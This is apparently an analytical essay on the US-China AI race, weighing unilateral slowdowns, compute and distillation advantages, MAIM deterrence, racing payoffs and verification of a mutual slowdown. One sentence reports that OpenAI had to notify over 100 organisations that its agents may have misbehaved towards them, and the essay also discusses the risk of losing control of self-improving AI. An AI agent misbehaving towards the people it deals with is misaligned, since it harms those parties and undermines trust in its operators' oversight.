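Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it. The second is that the American government would want to use its lead to improve safety, which the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing. The third is that nobody inside the United States could use the monopoly to become a dictator.

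### Could the United States slow down and stay ahead?

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be about twice as far behind if it had no American models to learn from. This estimate comes mostly from the Institute for Progress. A sixteenfold advantage in compute should produce a 13-month lead, but the institute estimates that copying erases about half of it, based on evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

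One of the two ways of slowing down that ChinaTalk considers is to restrict what American developers can put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If a sixteenfold compute advantage is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth about three and a quarter months. Halving its research compute would therefore set the United States back about three months, not halve its progress.

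The result also depends on what happens to copying when the gap shrinks. The table shows the lead that would eventually result if Chinese compute stayed the same:

| Share of research compute the US keeps | Compute advantage | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying is always worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
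| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | none |

The fourth column is probably more accurate than the fifth, because a follower that has nearly caught up has less left to copy. But there is little evidence for either, and an American government that cut research compute by three-quarters would be relying heavily on that evidence.

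The other way is to delay releases. Suppose learning from American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies release each new model six months later than they otherwise would. The Chinese companies would then be learning from models about six months older, so the balance between the two countries' best models may hardly change. The delay costs American companies some sales. It gives safety researchers more time before the public gets a model, but no more time before the developer builds the next one.

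ChinaTalk's figures don't quite fit together. It suspects that unreleased models add two months to the American lead, which would put China about nine months behind. In that case, either China recovers only four of the 13 months attributed to the American compute advantage by copying, or that advantage is worth more than 13 months.

Copying may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and when a model writes code on a customer's computer, its actions stay visible even if its reasoning is hidden. This matters because coding is the most important skill for automating AI research. If the safeguards hold, the American lead could grow by several months without anyone going faster, which would leave more room to slow down.

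### Is compute the real lead?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) thinks the argument about months of lead overlooks America's main advantage, which is compute. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean capping the compute developers use for research while they go on selling AI to customers. If the United States slowed its research this way, it would still have far more chips than China for running its models.

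A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast once the two have equally good models, because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the speed of discovery. The American company could then match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own compute and spend the rest on safety and security.

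Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many copies. If China used half its compute for research and all American developers together used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China. If three American companies each used that amount, the United States would still have 15 times as much left over. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

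Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow development much. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved towards them. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. It would also give companies time to protect their models from spies, which matters because a lead is of little use if China could quickly steal the models behind it.

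The essay raises three serious objections to its own argument. China might pool its compute in one national project while American companies stay separate. If the leading Chinese company holds less than about 29 percent of its country's compute, a pooled project would have more than any single American company, despite America's ninefold national advantage. American competition law would make it hard for those companies to pool theirs in response.

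Export controls might also fail. The whole argument depends on the compute gap, and Washington has already loosened the controls once, for the H200. The November rule should widen the gap, however, because the sixteenfold estimate includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The United States could also slow down too much, fall behind without noticing, and take a long time to catch up. By Parrack's figures, a company with twice its rival's research compute would progress about 1.4 times as fast, so it would need around a year and a half to rebuild a seven-month lead. That delay is tolerable in ordinary competition, but perhaps not if AI systems are about to take over AI research, when a few months could matter much more.

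Together, the two analyses make a good case that the United States could manage a moderate slowdown on its own. They also weaken Bessent's reason for refusing one. If learning from American models lets Chinese companies close about half of the lead that American compute should produce, they can't continue at full speed once those models stop improving. China would probably slow down too, even if it didn't choose to pause.

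### Would parity be safer?

Some strategists think the danger comes from either side pulling far ahead. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a state tried to build superintelligence before everyone else, its rivals would disable the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. They expected the threat of this response to keep any state from trying.

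If MAIM works, it limits how far any country can advance its AI. It also makes Anthropic's preferred scenario look dangerous, because a country with a large and growing lead is the one its rivals would want to sabotage.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works differently from mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can keep the peace without acting. Under MAIM, a state has to act first, against a project that may be harmless, based on its own judgment of how far the project has got. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND were among several experts who questioned the proposal when it came out. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites their reply in discussing why such a regime may be unstable.

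Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give further reasons to doubt that MAIM would work. Developers will improve their security, possibly with AI's help, until sabotage no longer works and only missiles can stop them. A government may wrongly believe that a rival is training a forbidden model in a particular building. The threat can deter only if everyone understands the rules. Bombing data centres also can't stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, so MAIM would at best buy time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think it deserves study, especially if a catastrophe seemed close, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war.

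Even without threats of sabotage, parity is only reassuring if both sides can see it, so a stable gap that everyone can measure may be safer than parity that nobody can confirm. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can count missiles and planes but can't measure AI capability in the same way. Two equally matched countries might each believe they would win a war, or each fear that the other was about to pull ahead.

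### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, which form a prisoner's dilemma, and then revise two of them:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff assumed by supporters of racing | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival doesn't | 4 | 3 |
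| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Its rival races and it doesn't | 0 | 0 |

The payoff is lower when both states race because speed increases separate risks, including war, misuse and loss of control. Solving the technical problem of making AI follow instructions would remove only some of these, and politicians can't write laws or negotiate treaties faster just because AI is improving faster. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because discovering that a model is dangerous helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

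A country may gain less from racing alone because winning may not give it control over anyone. Gaining control would probably take a very large lead, and rivals can steal models or sabotage the project before then. If AI systems improved themselves so quickly that nobody could catch up, the winning country might lose control of them.

The paper cautions against putting much weight on the exact numbers and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly correct, but in the revised table racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The argument therefore depends on a further claim, that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

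How much less likely? If *p* is the chance that the rival races when the country races too, and *q* is the chance when it doesn't, then

expected payoff from racing = 3 − 2*p*

expected payoff from restraint = 3 − 3*q*

Restraint is better only if it makes the rival more than a third less likely to race. For example, if China would be 90 percent likely to race if the United States sprinted, the United States should hold back only if that would bring the probability below 60 percent.

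Some evidence suggests that China's choice isn't fixed. Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't publicly talking or acting as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Researchers and models still move fairly freely, without the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that American-linked actors have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) finds that the two countries have different goals, which the word "race" obscures. The United States is ahead in large models and software, and China is ahead in AI for robots and other physical machines.

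Anthropic reads the evidence differently, citing tens of billions of dollars in state spending, military contracts for Chinese models and large-scale copying. This evidence shows that China wants to be a strong AI power and is willing to break American rules, but China could do both while staying a few months behind and never racing to build superintelligence. The main uncertainty is what China would do if it believed the United States was about to build superintelligence, and its present behaviour is weak evidence of that.

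### What would reciprocity and verification change?

A country can slow down alone only until its lead runs out. If the United States goes at half speed while China continues at full speed, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months. If both go at half speed, the gap in capability stays the same, and they can keep that pace for as long as both want to.

The obvious worry about an agreement is cheating. If one side secretly returns to full speed, it gains half a month of progress for every month that nobody notices. The other side therefore needs a lead of at least

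lead needed = difference in speed × (time to detect cheating + time to respond)

Suppose inspectors would discover a secret project within six months, and American developers would need two more months to return to full speed. The United States would then need a lead of four months, which is less than it has now. A lead of 12 months would cover two years of undetected cheating, and 24 months would cover four. When Qian asked officials in Washington how large a lead would be enough, they couldn't answer, and this calculation offers one answer. It also shows that better inspection can substitute for a bigger lead.

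Under the formula, the lead needed is much longer if the cheater has automated its research. At nine times the normal speed, eight months of secret work would produce six years of progress, and no realistic lead would cover that. An agreement would then have to let inspectors check how developers use AI in their own research, which is harder to observe than data centre construction. Chip counts will also become less informative as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

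Reciprocity could begin without a treaty. The United States could slow down a little, see whether China does the same, and keep to the slower pace only if it does. But a Chinese slowdown would be hard to interpret, because Chinese companies would have fewer American advances to copy and would slow down whether or not their government wanted them to. Only some form of inspection could show whether China was slowing down deliberately.

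The US and China are still a long way from agreeing to slow AI development. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new dialogue in which the two governments will exchange methods for testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

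Washington could use export controls to bargain for inspections. Under the November rule, American officials can already license foreign data centres to serve Chinese companies, and BIS expects exporters to keep records of those data centres' customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The government could grant more licences to Chinese companies that let inspectors see what they train. If that halved the American compute advantage, the American lead would shrink by between one and a half and three and a quarter months, depending on how copying works. If it also cut the time needed to detect cheating from 12 months to four, the lead the United States needs under a half-speed agreement would fall by four months. Someone who wants the lead as insurance should therefore take the trade, though it would be rejected by anyone who wants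 the largest possible lead.
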